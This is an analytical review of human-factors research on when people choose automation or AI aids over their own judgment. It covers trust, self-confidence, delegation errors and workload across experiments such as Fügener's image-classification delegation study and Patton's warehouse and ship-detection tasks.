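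Subtracting self-confidence from trust gives a convenient score, but that score contains more random error than either rating alone, because the variances of the two ratings' errors add. In Gao and Lee's model, for example, the random part of the preference has twice the variance of the random part of trust or self-confidence.

How much this matters depends on how closely the ratings are related. If trust and self-confidence vary equally and have unrelated errors, the statistical reliability of the difference, meaning the share of its variation that is real, is

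reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the two ratings − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose both ratings have a reliability of .80. If they are uncorrelated, the difference between them also has a reliability of .80. If they correlate at .50, perhaps because some people give high ratings to everything, the reliability of the difference falls to .60. It falls because subtraction removes the real variation that the ratings share but keeps the errors of both. At a correlation of .70, the reliability is only .33, and two thirds of the variation in the difference score is noise.

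A more serious problem is that only one of the two ratings may be related to use. Suppose that trust correlates with use at .50 and that self-confidence is unrelated to either. The difference between the two ratings would still correlate with use at about .35. In a reasonably large study this would be statistically significant, and the researcher might conclude that people compare the machine with themselves, although self-confidence had only added noise. The difference could also predict mode choice if only self-confidence mattered and trust added the noise.

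Holland and Neyedli's results show how easily this could arise. Their two groups differed in trust but not in self-confidence, so any difference between them in trust minus self-confidence would come from trust alone.

Subtracting self-confidence from trust also hides how high the ratings were. An operator who rates her trust at 9 and her self-confidence at 8 gets the same score as one who rates them at 3 and 2. The first has two good options and may pick either, while the second has two poor ones and might prefer to call for help.

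A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that an operator has no preference. One person may give a controller a 7 for working well most of the time, but expect much more of herself before she gives herself a 7. Someone who uses the two scales differently will appear to have a bias for or against automation. Lee found that estimated biases matched general attitudes. This is evidence that the biases reflect more than differences in how people use the scales, but it doesn't rule out that such differences contribute.

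Researchers can avoid several of these problems by entering trust and self-confidence into the analysis separately:

use = a + b × trust − c × self-confidence

The difference score, trust minus self-confidence, assumes that the two have equally strong and opposite effects on use of the automation. If a study finds that one more point of trust raises use by 8 percentage points and one more point of self-confidence lowers it by 1, people are hardly comparing the two, and the researcher should say that trust predicts use. If trust raises use by 5 points and self-confidence lowers it by 5, the difference score is a fair summary.

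Separate terms for trust and self-confidence work less well when the two ratings change together. Williams (2023) models them as coupled, and among Lewandowsky's participants both fell after the same faults. If they nearly always change together, an analysis can't reliably separate their effects, so the experimenter has to change one without the other, for instance by making manual control harder while the automation works as well as before.

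## Do people judge correctly whether they or the machine is better?

An operator who weighs her trust in a controller against her confidence in herself may misjudge either the controller or herself. Suppose a dairy's controller pasteurises 92 per cent of the milk, and three operators each pasteurise 85 per cent by hand. All three would do better with the controller on, but all three use manual control.

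| Operator | What she thinks she achieves | What she thinks the controller achieves | Why she chooses manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 92% | She overrates herself |
| B | 85% | 80% | She underrates the controller |
| C | 85% | 92% | She knows the controller is better but wants to run the pump herself |

Their logs would be identical, although only B underrates the controller. Accurate figures for her own results should persuade A to switch, and accurate figures for the controller should persuade B, but neither would change C's mind.

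### Appraisal errors and intent errors

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, identified three causes of misuse and disuse. People may not recognise that they can choose between manual and automatic control (a recognition error), they may misjudge how useful an option is (an appraisal error), or they may knowingly pick the option with the lower expected outcome (an action error). Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, call a knowing choice of the worse option an intent error and point out that researchers had studied appraisal errors far more.

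Operators A and B make appraisal errors, and C makes an intent error. C's choice is an error only when judged by how much milk she pasteurises, and it may suit her if she values being in control enough.

Experimenters can try to separate appraisal errors from intent errors by telling some participants how well they and the machine have done. Suppose 80 of 100 people wrongly choose manual control without this feedback, and 50 of another 100 do so with it. Appraisal errors then account for about 30 of the 80 wrong choices made without feedback. The other 50 look like intent errors, but some of these people may have disbelieved the feedback or expected to improve. To check, experimenters can ask participants, just before the choice, how many errors they expect themselves and the machine to make.

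### Whose answers should count?

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base. Each photograph appeared for three quarters of a second, and about half contained the soldier. Students decided whether the soldier was there and rated their confidence before they saw the answer of a "contrast detector", which the experimenters described as a program that scanned the photograph for signs of a human being.

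After the last photograph, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Among students who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81 per cent chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck, the detector made half as many errors as the students, and 67 per cent still chose to ignore it.

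These choices cost the students little money. If a student was right 80 per cent of the time and the detector 90 per cent, she would lose 50 cents on average by relying on herself. Even a mild preference for her own answers could outweigh that loss.

The students also wrote down their reasons. In one experiment, 23 per cent said they trusted the detector less than they trusted themselves. People don't always know or admit why they chose something, but if these explanations are accurate, most students who kept their own answers did so for reasons other than distrust.

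Some students had sound reasons for relying on themselves. Among those who learned that they and the detector had made about the same number of errors, 71 per cent wrote that they would earn no more by relying on it. Other students felt obliged to rely on themselves, for instance because it seemed fairer to be paid for their own work. Of the students whose aid was supposedly another person, 44 per cent gave such a reason, compared with 17 per cent of those who had the detector.

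In a 2000 experiment, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce showed students the detector's superior results after every trial, at the end, or both. This additional feedback reduced disuse, so at least some of the disuse must have come from appraisal errors, in which students misjudged whether they or the detector performed better.

The timing of the detector's answer may matter too. In another experiment with the same photographs, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own, and knew that it was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. They erred an estimated 27 per cent of the time when the detector was wrong and 13 per cent when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that when an aid's answer comes first, people misuse the aid more than they disuse it.

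That conclusion depends on how we count errors. If we treat the two figures as error rates per photograph, a student with the 90 per cent detector would make about 5 errors by agreeing with it when it was wrong and 23 by disagreeing when it was right. She might also have made some of the 5 errors without the detector. The experiments differed in more than timing, because these students decided whether to accept advice on each photograph, whereas the others chose once whose answers would count.

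### Competing with the machine

Beck, McKinney and colleagues tested whether people reject automation because they feel they are competing with it. They call this a John Henry effect, after the steel driver in American folklore who raced a steam drill. Operators learned how many errors they and an automated device had made in a target-detection task. "Self-reliant" operators then chose between their own performance and the device's, while "other-reliant" operators chose between another person's and the device's.

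The self-reliant operators disused the device more and misused it less, so their bias towards themselves hurt them when the device was better and helped them when it wasn't. If they had only been confused about the error counts, we would expect more mistakes in both directions. Beck and colleagues take this pattern as strong support for the idea that people's investment in their own performance leads to intent errors.

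Some of these may still have been appraisal errors. An operator may blame her own mistakes on bad luck or lack of practice, but take a stranger's at face value. Either way, someone who saw only the choices could easily conclude that the self-reliant operators trusted the device less, when the experimenters had changed the alternative to the device.

### When do people avoid algorithms, and when do they prefer them?

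Students in the soldier experiments didn't start out with a low opinion of automation. Before the task, those who were going to work with the detector expected it to make about 14 errors in 200 photographs (93 per cent correct), while those who were going to receive a human partner's answers expected about 46 errors (77 per cent correct).

High expectations of machines may make disappointment more likely. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, report three experiments with nearly 275 students, who tended to rely on themselves. The students favoured automated aids over human ones in what they said, but were more likely to disuse the automated aids in their choices. Dzindolet and colleagues explain this by assuming that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines hardly ever fail. Someone who expects this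 may forgive a colleague's error but see the same error by a machine as a sign that it is no good.

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported a similar reaction to algorithms that make predictions, which they called algorithm aversion. According to *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), people who saw an algorithm err lost much more confidence in it than in humans who made mistakes in the same task. They relied on its advice less even when it outperformed people.

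In 2019, Logg and colleagues found an apparently opposite result. Across several prediction tasks, people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from other people, which the researchers called algorithm appreciation. Most of the academics they surveyed had not expected this.

Fügener and colleagues see no contradiction, because Dietvorst's experiments concern people's reactions to errors and do not show a general dislike of algorithms. The soldier experiments fit this reading, since students expected the detector to do better than a person before they had seen either at work. These experiments also suggest that it matters whether the alternative to the algorithm is another person or oneself. A student could think the detector better than another student and still prefer her own answers to both. A preference for an algorithm over someone else's advice is therefore poor evidence that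 people will let it do their own work.

More recent evidence suggests that people also don't take full advantage of very good aids. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between participants, and compared their results with those of an optimal strategy. Participants always fell short of the optimum, and by the most when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

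This needn't mean that people dislike good aids more than mediocre ones. Suppose someone who is right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question sides with the aid in half of their disagreements, picked at random. If the aid is also right 70 per cent of the time, she does as well as if she had always followed it. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, the same behaviour makes her right 82.5 per cent of the time, 12.5 percentage points less than if she had always followed it. The study's similar conclusion is that people don't increase their dependence enough when an aid improves or a task gets harder.

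### Which tasks do people hand over?

Even people who are happy to use a machine may give it the wrong tasks. In an experiment by Fügener and colleagues, 449 online workers classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects by choosing among ten labels. One group of 154 people could delegate any photograph to an AI, the image classifier Inception v3. They knew how accurate it was overall but didn't see its answers. Each correct answer earned them five cents, whether it was theirs or the AI's.

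People working alone got 71.7 per cent right, and the AI alone got 77.0 per cent. People who could delegate to the AI got 74.0 per cent, which was not a statistically reliable gain over working alone and was less than they would have got by delegating everything.

Better still, they could have delegated only the photographs they would get wrong. Fügener and colleagues calculate that on 89.9 per cent of the photographs, either the person or the AI was right. Since 71.7 + 77.0 − 89.9 = 58.8, both were right on about 59 photographs in 100, and the other figures follow:

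| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 59 | 13 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 10 |

The people who could delegate gained about two correct answers, whereas someone who delegated exactly the 28 photographs she would have got wrong would gain 18.

The AI was much better at delegating. Fügener and colleagues paired it with each of another 146 people, who had classified all the photographs themselves. If the AI estimated its chance of being right at less than 71.7 per cent, the average accuracy of people working alone, the person's answer counted, and otherwise the AI's did. These pairs classified an average of 87.0 per cent of the photographs correctly. The AI's estimates averaged 76.9 per cent, almost exactly its actual accuracy, and evidently also tended to be lower for the photographs it got wrong.

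To find out why people delegated badly, the researchers ran a second experiment with 453 workers, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every photograph they rated below 4. For the third group, a computer applied this rule.

| Group | Photographs delegated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Free to delegate | 13.1% | 74.8% |
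| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who learned the rule delegated more than twice as much, so Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to use the AI but lacked metaknowledge, or knowledge of what they knew. On photographs that at least 70 per cent of people could classify, people were more certain about the easier ones. On the 41 harder photographs, neither their certainty nor how often they delegated depended on the difficulty.

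This test uses average difficulty, which may understate what individuals know about themselves. A dog breeder, for example, could be rightly certain about a terrier that most people find hard to identify. People look better informed when we compare their certainty with their own accuracy. In the group that was free to delegate, people gave correct answers for 43 per cent of the photographs they kept at the lowest level of certainty, 52 and 68 per cent at the next two levels, and 87 per cent at the highest. They had a fair idea of which answers were doubtful, but it wasn't good enough for them to delegate well.

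The rule may also have been less helpful than it looked, because the photographs people found hard were often hard for the AI too. Suppose people in the enforced group correctly classified 87 per cent of the photographs they kept, as the first group did at the highest level of certainty. For overall accuracy to reach 77.5 per cent, the AI would have needed to classify only about 59 per cent of the delegated photographs correctly. Keeping a photograph at certainty level 3, where people were right 68 per cent of the time, may then not have been a mistake. Before researchers call a choice an appraisal error, they need to know how accurate the machine is on those particular cases, as well as on average.

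The evidence that people were willing to delegate is also imperfect. People in the enforced group tended to report high certainty however hard the photograph was. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some may have exaggerated their certainty to stop the computer from delegating. If they did this knowing the AI was more likely to be right, they were making intent errors.

In February 2021 the researchers added an experiment with 289 people to test the effect of feedback. After each photograph, one group saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. This group delegated 12.4 per cent of the photographs, and the group without feedback delegated 12.0 per cent. Algorithm aversion might have led us to expect less delegation with feedback, because people saw all the AI's errors.

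At least half the people in each group delegated no more than one photograph in 100, so delegation could hardly fall but could rise a great deal. These participants got only about 54 per cent right, and delegating everything would have given them about 23 more correct answers. The researchers link the low scores to a general decline in the performance of online workers during the pandemic, and some participants may have paid too little attention to learn from the feedback. Still, trouble choosing which photographs to delegate is an unlikely explanation for so little delegation, because participants could have done much better by delegating them all.

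People may delegate to save time as well as to improve accuracy. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes delegation as a choice people can make when they believe an AI will do a task more effectively or efficiently than they would. For example, someone may give an AI a photograph that she could classify herself. People who work with current general-purpose AI models also have a harder time judging whether they or the AI is better than Fügener's participants did, who had one kind of task and one accuracy figure to go by.

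### Using a machine and checking it

People who decide to use a machine still have to decide how closely to check it. Drzakowski measured the two decisions separately in her luggage-screening study. Students could ask the automatic screener for a recommendation, but then had to decide for themselves whether to search or clear the bag. She measured use as the share of bags for which they asked for a recommendation, and monitoring by how often they disagreed with the screener, particularly when it was wrong.

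Half of the students learned that the screener was right 85 per cent of the time and never broke down. For the others, it was right 65 per cent of the time and broke down on about a quarter of the bags. Drzakowski also gave students false feedback after a minute's practice, telling them they had been right on either 90 or 45 per cent of the bags. Students who believed the 90 per cent figure would think themselves better than either screener, and those who believed the 45 per cent figure would think themselves worse than either.

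As the study's results on self-confidence suggest, this comparison was only weakly related to how much students used the screener. One reason may be that students could ask for a recommendation without having to follow it. Even a student who was better than the screener could benefit from a second opinion, while a student who was worse might not want to wait five seconds for one.

Students used the screener so rarely that Drzakowski had to change the experiment, making it come on automatically with every bag for about half of the participants. The average use across both groups implies that students with a choice consulted it on only about 16 per cent of bags. Each scan lost them less than a point in time penalties, compared with the 100 points they earned for finding a weapon, but it also left less time for other bags. We can't tell whether students consulted the screener too little without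 knowing how much its recommendations improved their decisions.

Students sensibly used the screener more on images that Drzakowski had designed to be difficult, with more objects in the bag and the weapon partly hidden or turned at an angle. People can evidently recognise large differences in difficulty, even if Fügener's participants couldn't tell how hard one difficult photograph was compared with another.

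Drzakowski's results on trust depend on which decision we look at. Trust predicted students' use of the screener whether she measured it before or after the task. Liking for the screener predicted use better, with a correlation of .61, and once Drzakowski took liking into account, trust no longer significantly predicted use. But she measured liking only after the task, so students may have come to like the screener because they had used it.

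Students who trusted the screener more after the task had disagreed with it less often, but trust before the task didn't reliably predict how often they disagreed. Trust may have made students less watchful, but those who caught the screener making mistakes would also have had good reason to trust it less by the end.

Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of monitoring, because a student may check an image carefully, miss the knife and agree with a wrong recommendation. Students caught more of the screener's errors on easy images than on difficult ones, as we would expect if catching an error takes skill as well as attention. In a further analysis, trust before the task was related to how many errors students caught on the difficult images, where they could least rely on their own eyes, but not on the easy ones.

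## Does a heavier workload lead people to choose automation?

Drzakowski's students consulted the automatic screener more often when a bag was hard to search, but they could have done this without trusting the screener more. Workload could mislead researchers in a similar way. If overloaded operators leave the pump to a controller they distrust, researchers who use the control logs to measure trust will conclude that operators trust the controller most when they're busiest.

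### What counts as workload

Researchers use the word "workload" for several things, which Patton separates:

| | What it is | For the pump operator |
|---|---|---|
| Task load | The objective demand of the task itself | How many pumps she has to run |
| Concurrent load | The demand of another task or of the surroundings | How often the phone rings while she runs the pump |
| Performance | How well she does the task, which gets worse once she has no attention to spare | The share of milk she pasteurises |
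| Rated workload | The effort she reports | Her answer on a five-point scale |

These don't always change together. An operator with attention to spare may run two pumps as well as she runs one, so her performance would stay the same even though she was working harder. Her rating of her workload might reflect the extra effort, but Patton suspects that people in very demanding tasks can't judge their workload accurately.

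Automation also helps more directly with some demands than with others. If the operator has too many pumps to run, a controller takes over part of that work. If the phone keeps ringing, the controller helps only by freeing her attention for the calls, and she may not think to hand over the pump.

### The experiments of the 1990s

In *Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation*, Riley (1995) examined how pilots decide whether to use automation. In Riley's experiments of the 1990s, students and pilots could turn automation on or off while the task's difficulty, its risk and the automation's reliability varied. According to Patton, difficulty did not seem to affect the choice. People who did the task badly by hand were no more likely to use the automation than people who did it well. Self-confidence did affect the choice, although it was a poor guide to their competence.

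Patton points out that Riley varied many things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each. Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. One pilot may engage the autopilot when things get busy, while another disengages it because he doesn't want to supervise a machine as well. Parasuraman and Riley concluded in 1997 that workload can influence the use of automation, but that interactions between factors and large differences between people make use hard to predict.

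In *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation* (Harris, Hancock and colleagues, 1995), people tracked a target while managing resources and monitoring several displays. Automating the tracking improved their resource management and made their monitoring slower but more accurate. It also lowered their rated workload, though they tired just as quickly. People with seven hours of training performed better when they could switch the tracking between manual and automatic as they liked than when they had to use either mode throughout.

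Patton reports that difficulty had no effect on the choice in this study either, but the study had only ten participants. With ten people each working at two levels of difficulty, a study has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference in use that is as large as the standard deviation of that difference across people. It would usually fail to detect a moderate effect. The participants could also have responded to load in a way that doesn't show up in averages. For example, someone might hand over the tracking for twenty seconds while the resources need attention and then take it back, and do this about equally often in easy and hard sessions. The better performance under free choice suggests that the trained participants switched at useful moments.

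Two later studies fit the early results. In the route-planning experiment by de Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis, people who planned badly by hand were no more likely than others to use the automatic planner. Chavaillaz and colleagues found in 2016 that rated workload was unrelated to people's use of automation in a system with several automation levels.

### When the aid is always on

Harder tasks usually make people depend more on aids they can't turn off. Patton cites four studies, published between 2004 and 2011, in which people followed such aids more as either the aided task or a second task became harder. Two studies from 2022 suggest the opposite.

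Patton found only three usable studies that varied load and reported both trust and behaviour, and their results conflict. In Chien and colleagues' study, people under high load trusted the automation more and followed its alerts more, but they relied on the absence of alerts most under low load. In Zhang and Yang's study, load changed neither trust nor reliance.

In the remaining study, by Karpinsky, Chancey and Yamani, people doing a simulated flight task looked at the automated task less when their workload was higher, and they also rated their trust in the automation lower. Since people who trust automation tend to monitor it less, a researcher with only the eye-tracking data would have wrongly concluded that trust had risen. The participants presumably looked away because their other tasks needed more attention.

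Accepting a recommendation already on the screen takes almost no effort, and a person can do it when she feels unsure. To turn an aid on, she must realise she needs help and then act, possibly while she is already busy. If she has to choose before the task starts, she must also predict how hard it will be. Expectations alone can matter. In a 2010 experiment by Schwark and colleagues, people agreed more with an always-on aid when the researchers told them a trial would be difficult, whether or not it was.

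### A harder second task

Patton ran three larger experiments to test whether difficulty really has so little effect when people can turn automation on and off. The experiments don't seem to have been published in a journal, and the dissertation's text and tables don't match in places.

The first used a simulated warehouse. On one side of the screen, a truck took 19 to 29 seconds to fill with packages, and participants then had three seconds to dispatch it by clicking a button. On the other side, they had four seconds to match a four-letter package code to one of four options. In the easy version the options looked quite different, and in the hard version they used similar letters, such as O, Q and C. The automation helped only with the truck, displaying "DISPATCH" in large red letters when the truck was full. It was wrong on two of every 15 trucks, missing one and announcing another too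 early.

Participants did one block by hand and one with the automation at each level of difficulty, then chose one mode for another block. Patton recruited 155 undergraduates and excluded five, but the reported statistics imply that the analysis covers 143.

With the harder codes, participants matched 81 per cent of packages correctly instead of 93 per cent, and dispatched 57 per cent of trucks on time instead of 63 per cent. They also rated their workload higher, at 3.55 on a five-point scale compared with 3.33. But the share who chose the automation did not differ significantly, at 60 per cent in the hard version and 55 per cent in the easy one.

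The test statistic implies that 50 people chose differently at the two levels. Of these, 29 used the automation only with the hard codes and 21 only with the easy ones. From these numbers, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 15. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the second task, but not a moderate one.

Participants' confidence in handling the trucks by hand hardly differed between the two versions. (It was slightly lower with the hard codes according to the text, but slightly higher according to the summary table.) They evidently noticed that they were working harder, but not that they were dispatching fewer trucks on time. Even those who noticed the drop may have blamed the codes, which the automation couldn't directly help them with.

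Trust and self-confidence were more closely related to the choice. People who never chose the automation trusted it less than those who chose it once or twice, but those who chose it twice trusted it no more than those who chose it once. Self-confidence was highest among people who never chose the automation and lowest among those who chose it twice.

People also chose the automation more often if they completed the manual block before the automated one (65 per cent of choices) than if they started with the automation (51 per cent). Patton had expected the opposite, and suggests that the benefit of the automation is more obvious to people who have already struggled without it. The two groups did not differ in trust minus self-confidence.

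The design doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that both groups tended to keep the mode they had just used. People who began by hand had just finished a block with the automation when they chose, and people who began with the automation had just finished a block by hand. Lee and Moray's equation has a term for this tendency, and Gao and Lee's threshold would also produce it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could add a short break or a neutral task before the choice, or have some people do a third block so that their first and last modes are the same.

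### More ships to watch

In the second experiment, Patton made the automated task itself harder. Fifty people on the recruitment site Prolific each steered a ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its moves. The rest patrolled or headed for a fixed point. All the other ships moved only when the participant's ship did, so participants could test a suspicion by changing direction. After 6 to 35 moves, they had to identify the hostile ship and say what it was doing.

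The aid outlined suspicious ships in yellow, or in red if its confidence was higher. Participants completed 16 trials by hand and 16 with the aid. For the eight trials that followed, the aid was off by default, but participants could turn it on at any point up to the sixth move, by which time they had seen how many ships there were.

| | 5 ships | 10 ships | 15 ships | 20 ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
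| Correct without the aid | 36% | 28% | 26% | 16% |
| Correct with the aid | 54% | 39% | 43% | 35% |
| Trials on which people chose the aid | 52% | 55% | 59% | 63% |

Use of the automation rose steadily with the number of ships, but the rise was small, and the test across all four levels was not significant. Patton then compared only 5 ships with 20, and the difference was significant (p = .03). Comparing the extremes is a reasonable way to test whether a large change in load matters, but a follow-up test after a non-significant result is weak evidence. The text also gives overall use as 67 per cent, which can't be right if the four levels average 57 per cent.

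Participants had no obvious reason to trust the aid more with 20 ships, because it was less accurate then. By the end of a trial it had highlighted the hostile ship 89 per cent of the time with 5 ships and 62 per cent with 20. It improved participants' accuracy by about the same amount in both cases, 18 percentage points with 5 ships and 19 with 20. But it may have saved more effort when there were more ships to watch. Patton, Wickens and Smith, in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, studied a similar task in which people got the aid without having to choose it. Those people often followed its advice, and they answered faster and more accurately.

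People who did badly on their own were no more likely to use the aid (the correlation between unaided accuracy and use was .007). Use correlated at .20 with how much the aid had improved a person's results, which is too low to be reliable with 50 people. Participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, but with only four trials at each level in each mode, they would have had trouble telling how much the aid was helping them.

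### Use can rise while trust stays the same

The third experiment was meant to test whether a task's perceived difficulty matters separately from its actual difficulty. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025) cites earlier suggestions that people choose badly when to use automation because they misjudge how difficult a task is. *Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* (2025) proposes that difficulty affects delegation, drawing on the finding that people tend to think they are better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones.

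Patton tried to change how hard a task with 15 ships seemed by having some people start with 2 ships and others with 28, but among the 86 people analysed, both groups found 15 ships about equally difficult. They also used the aid about equally often with 15 ships. The figures for the two groups are 73 and 80 per cent in the text and 70 and 83 per cent in the tables, but neither difference between the groups looks reliable in a sample of this size.

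The experiment was still useful as a test of large changes in load:

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Rated difficulty by hand (1 to 5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.49 |
| Self-confidence (1 to 5) | 3.31 | 2.37 | 2.17 |
| Trials on which people chose the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |

The 45 and 83 per cent come from different people, since each group could choose the aid with either 2 or 28 ships, but not both. The safest comparison is within the group of 41 that started with 2 ships, whose use of the aid rose from 45 per cent to 70 or 73 per cent with 15 ships. They always did the 15 ships second, so practice could have contributed to the increase. But the other group also did 15 ships second and used the aid no more than they had with 28.

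In the group that started with 2 ships, trust was 3.20 with 2 ships and 3.21 with 15, but use rose by at least 25 percentage points. A researcher who treated use as a measure of trust would have wrongly reported a large increase in trust. Self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. These people seem to have used the aid more because they had become less confident, because the task had become more laborious, or both. Some may also have thought they didn't need an aid to watch only two ships.

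These results confirm that load can change the choice without changing trust, but they don't show that trust stops mattering when people are overloaded. The correlation between trust and use was −.21 with 2 ships, .16 with 15 and .31 with 28, so if anything, trust was more closely related to use under heavy load. The gap between −.21 and .31 is larger than we would usually expect by chance from groups of 41 and 45, but it is one of many comparisons in the experiment and needs to be replicated. The explanation may be that with 2 ships, people who felt able to do the task could ignore the aid whatever they thought of it. With 28, hardly anyone could manage well alone, so the choice would have depended mainly on whether the aid seemed any good.

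### What the regression adds

Patton used logistic regression to separate the influences on the choice by estimating how each one changed the odds of using the aid (the chance of using it divided by the chance of not using it). When the analysis included trust, self-confidence, rated workload and rated difficulty, the coefficients were 0.39 for trust and −0.53 for self-confidence. Each additional point of trust therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.48 (e to the power 0.39), and each additional point of self-confidence multiplied them by about 0.59.

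Suppose a participant has a 50 per cent chance of using the aid. If she trusted it one point more, that chance would rise to about 60 per cent. If she were one point more confident in herself instead, it would fall to about 37 per cent. The estimate for trust is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a doubling of the odds.

Rated workload and rated difficulty did not significantly predict use of the automation. The dissertation's abstract still says that perceived workload influenced use, apparently because average ratings and average use both rose as the number of ships increased from 2 to 15. These averages can't separate the effect of perceived workload from the effect of the number of ships.

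When Patton added the number of ships to the analysis, both that number and self-confidence predicted use of the automation, but trust was no longer significant. Trust had been slightly higher with 28 ships than with 15, so some of its apparent effect may have been due to workload. Trust may still have had an effect, because a barely significant estimate can easily lose significance when an analysis gains another variable.

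The regression also probably didn't fully separate load from self-confidence. It was set up so that every extra ship multiplies the odds of use by the same amount, about 1.06, which means that going from 2 to 15 ships should have the same effect as going from 15 to 28. In the averages, the odds rose more than fourfold over the first 13 added ships and by only about 40 per cent over the next 13. Self-confidence similarly dropped a lot at first and then a little. Part of the effect of load could therefore have been attributed to self-confidence, which matched the pattern of use better than a straight line did. The correlations at a fixed number of ships avoid this problem. Self-confidence correlated with use at −.30 with 2 ships and −.18 with 15, which suggests that it has some influence apart from load. With 28 ships the correlation was −.09, which is little sign of such an influence.

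Patton also asked participants directly whether they or the automation was better at the task, to avoid subtracting one rating from another. The combined answers correlated with use at .24, compared with .32 for trust minus self-confidence. The direct question may have missed something that the separate ratings captured, such as how much a person cares about being right, but a difference this small could also be due to chance.

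### Ratings taken after the choice

In all three experiments, participants rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing whether to use the automation. Patton used this order in the warehouse experiment to avoid prompting people to think about trust while they were deciding. This was sensible, because someone who had just given the automation a low rating might feel awkward turning it on.

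The drawback is that the choice can affect the ratings. A participant in the warehouse study who chose to work by hand got another block of practice, which could have made her more confident, while one who chose the automation got another block to see how it performed. People may also come to trust an aid because they have depended on it, as Sheridan suggested. Either process would produce a link between the ratings and use even if neither trust nor self-confidence had influenced the choice.

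Everyone in the ship experiments had to use the aid before they could choose it, so Patton could have collected ratings from half of the participants after they had used it but before they chose. If the link between ratings and use had been equally strong whether people gave their ratings before or after choosing, the timing of the ratings would have been a much less likely explanation for it.

Ratings of workload have the same problem. Harris and colleagues found that people reported less workload when automation did their tracking. If a participant turns on the aid because she feels overloaded, and it works, she may afterwards report the same ordinary workload as someone who never felt overloaded and never used the aid. If the regression used ratings from the blocks in which people could choose, it could therefore have failed to detect an influence of felt workload on that choice. However,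 Ranes and colleagues' aviators reported more workload when they followed a prompt to use automation.

### How large does the change in load have to be?

Patton concludes that load affects the choice when the automated task itself gets harder, but not when a second task does. The warehouse and ship experiments differed in other ways too. The harder package codes raised rated workload by only about a fifth of a point, while going from 2 ships to 15 raised rated difficulty by 1.7 points. Participants in the warehouse experiment chose once per block, whereas those in the ship experiment chose on every trial and could see the difficulty before they decided.

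The size of the increase in difficulty clearly matters, because making the automated task harder did not always lead people to use the automation more. Going from 15 ships to 28 lowered accuracy further, but participants rated the task as only slightly harder and hardly increased their use of the aid. Their use was already close to 80 per cent, which left less room for it to rise. Drzakowski's students did use the screener more when the X-ray images were difficult, but this was again a large change in the task that the automation could do.

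So far, the evidence therefore supports an effect of workload when the automated task becomes much harder and people can see that it has. For a second task done at the same time, the evidence covers only a modest increase in difficulty. A dairy operator with three phones ringing and an alarm sounding has a far heavier second task than anyone in the warehouse, and may well switch the pump to automatic control.

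## How do costs, rewards and the wish for control affect the choice?

An operator who hands over the pump to answer the phones gains something on her other work. She also pays a price, since she has to set the controller up and keep an eye on it. If she cared only about results, she would choose automatic control when

reward × believed machine success + gains on other work − cost of engaging and monitoring > reward × believed own success

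In this comparison, how likely a person thinks the machine is to succeed is the part closest to trust, and how likely she thinks she is to succeed herself is close to self-confidence. Costs, rewards and the wish for control can change her choice even when both beliefs stay the same.

Suppose a good batch of milk is worth 10 to her, and she expects to succeed by hand 80 per cent of the time. Engaging and monitoring the controller costs her 1.

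| | She thinks the controller is better (0.85) | She thinks the controller is worse (0.72) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward from the controller | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Gain on other work | 0 | 2 |
| Cost of engaging and monitoring | −1 | −1 |
| Value of automatic control | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Value of manual control | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Better choice | Manual | Automatic |

A researcher who inferred her opinion of the controller from the mode would get it wrong both times.

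The cost of using the controller matters less when the reward is larger. If using it costs 1 and brings no gain on other work, the controller has to be 10 percentage points better than the operator to justify its use when a batch is worth 10, but only 1 point better when a batch is worth 100. Small costs therefore distort the choice most when little depends on the result, as in many laboratory experiments. Raising the reward should bring the choice closer to people's beliefs, unless the higher stakes also make them check the machine more carefully.

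### An autopilot that was not worth engaging

Kirlik (1993) modelled why people may sensibly leave a helpful aid unused. The technical report behind the article, *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (1991), describes the task and the model in detail.

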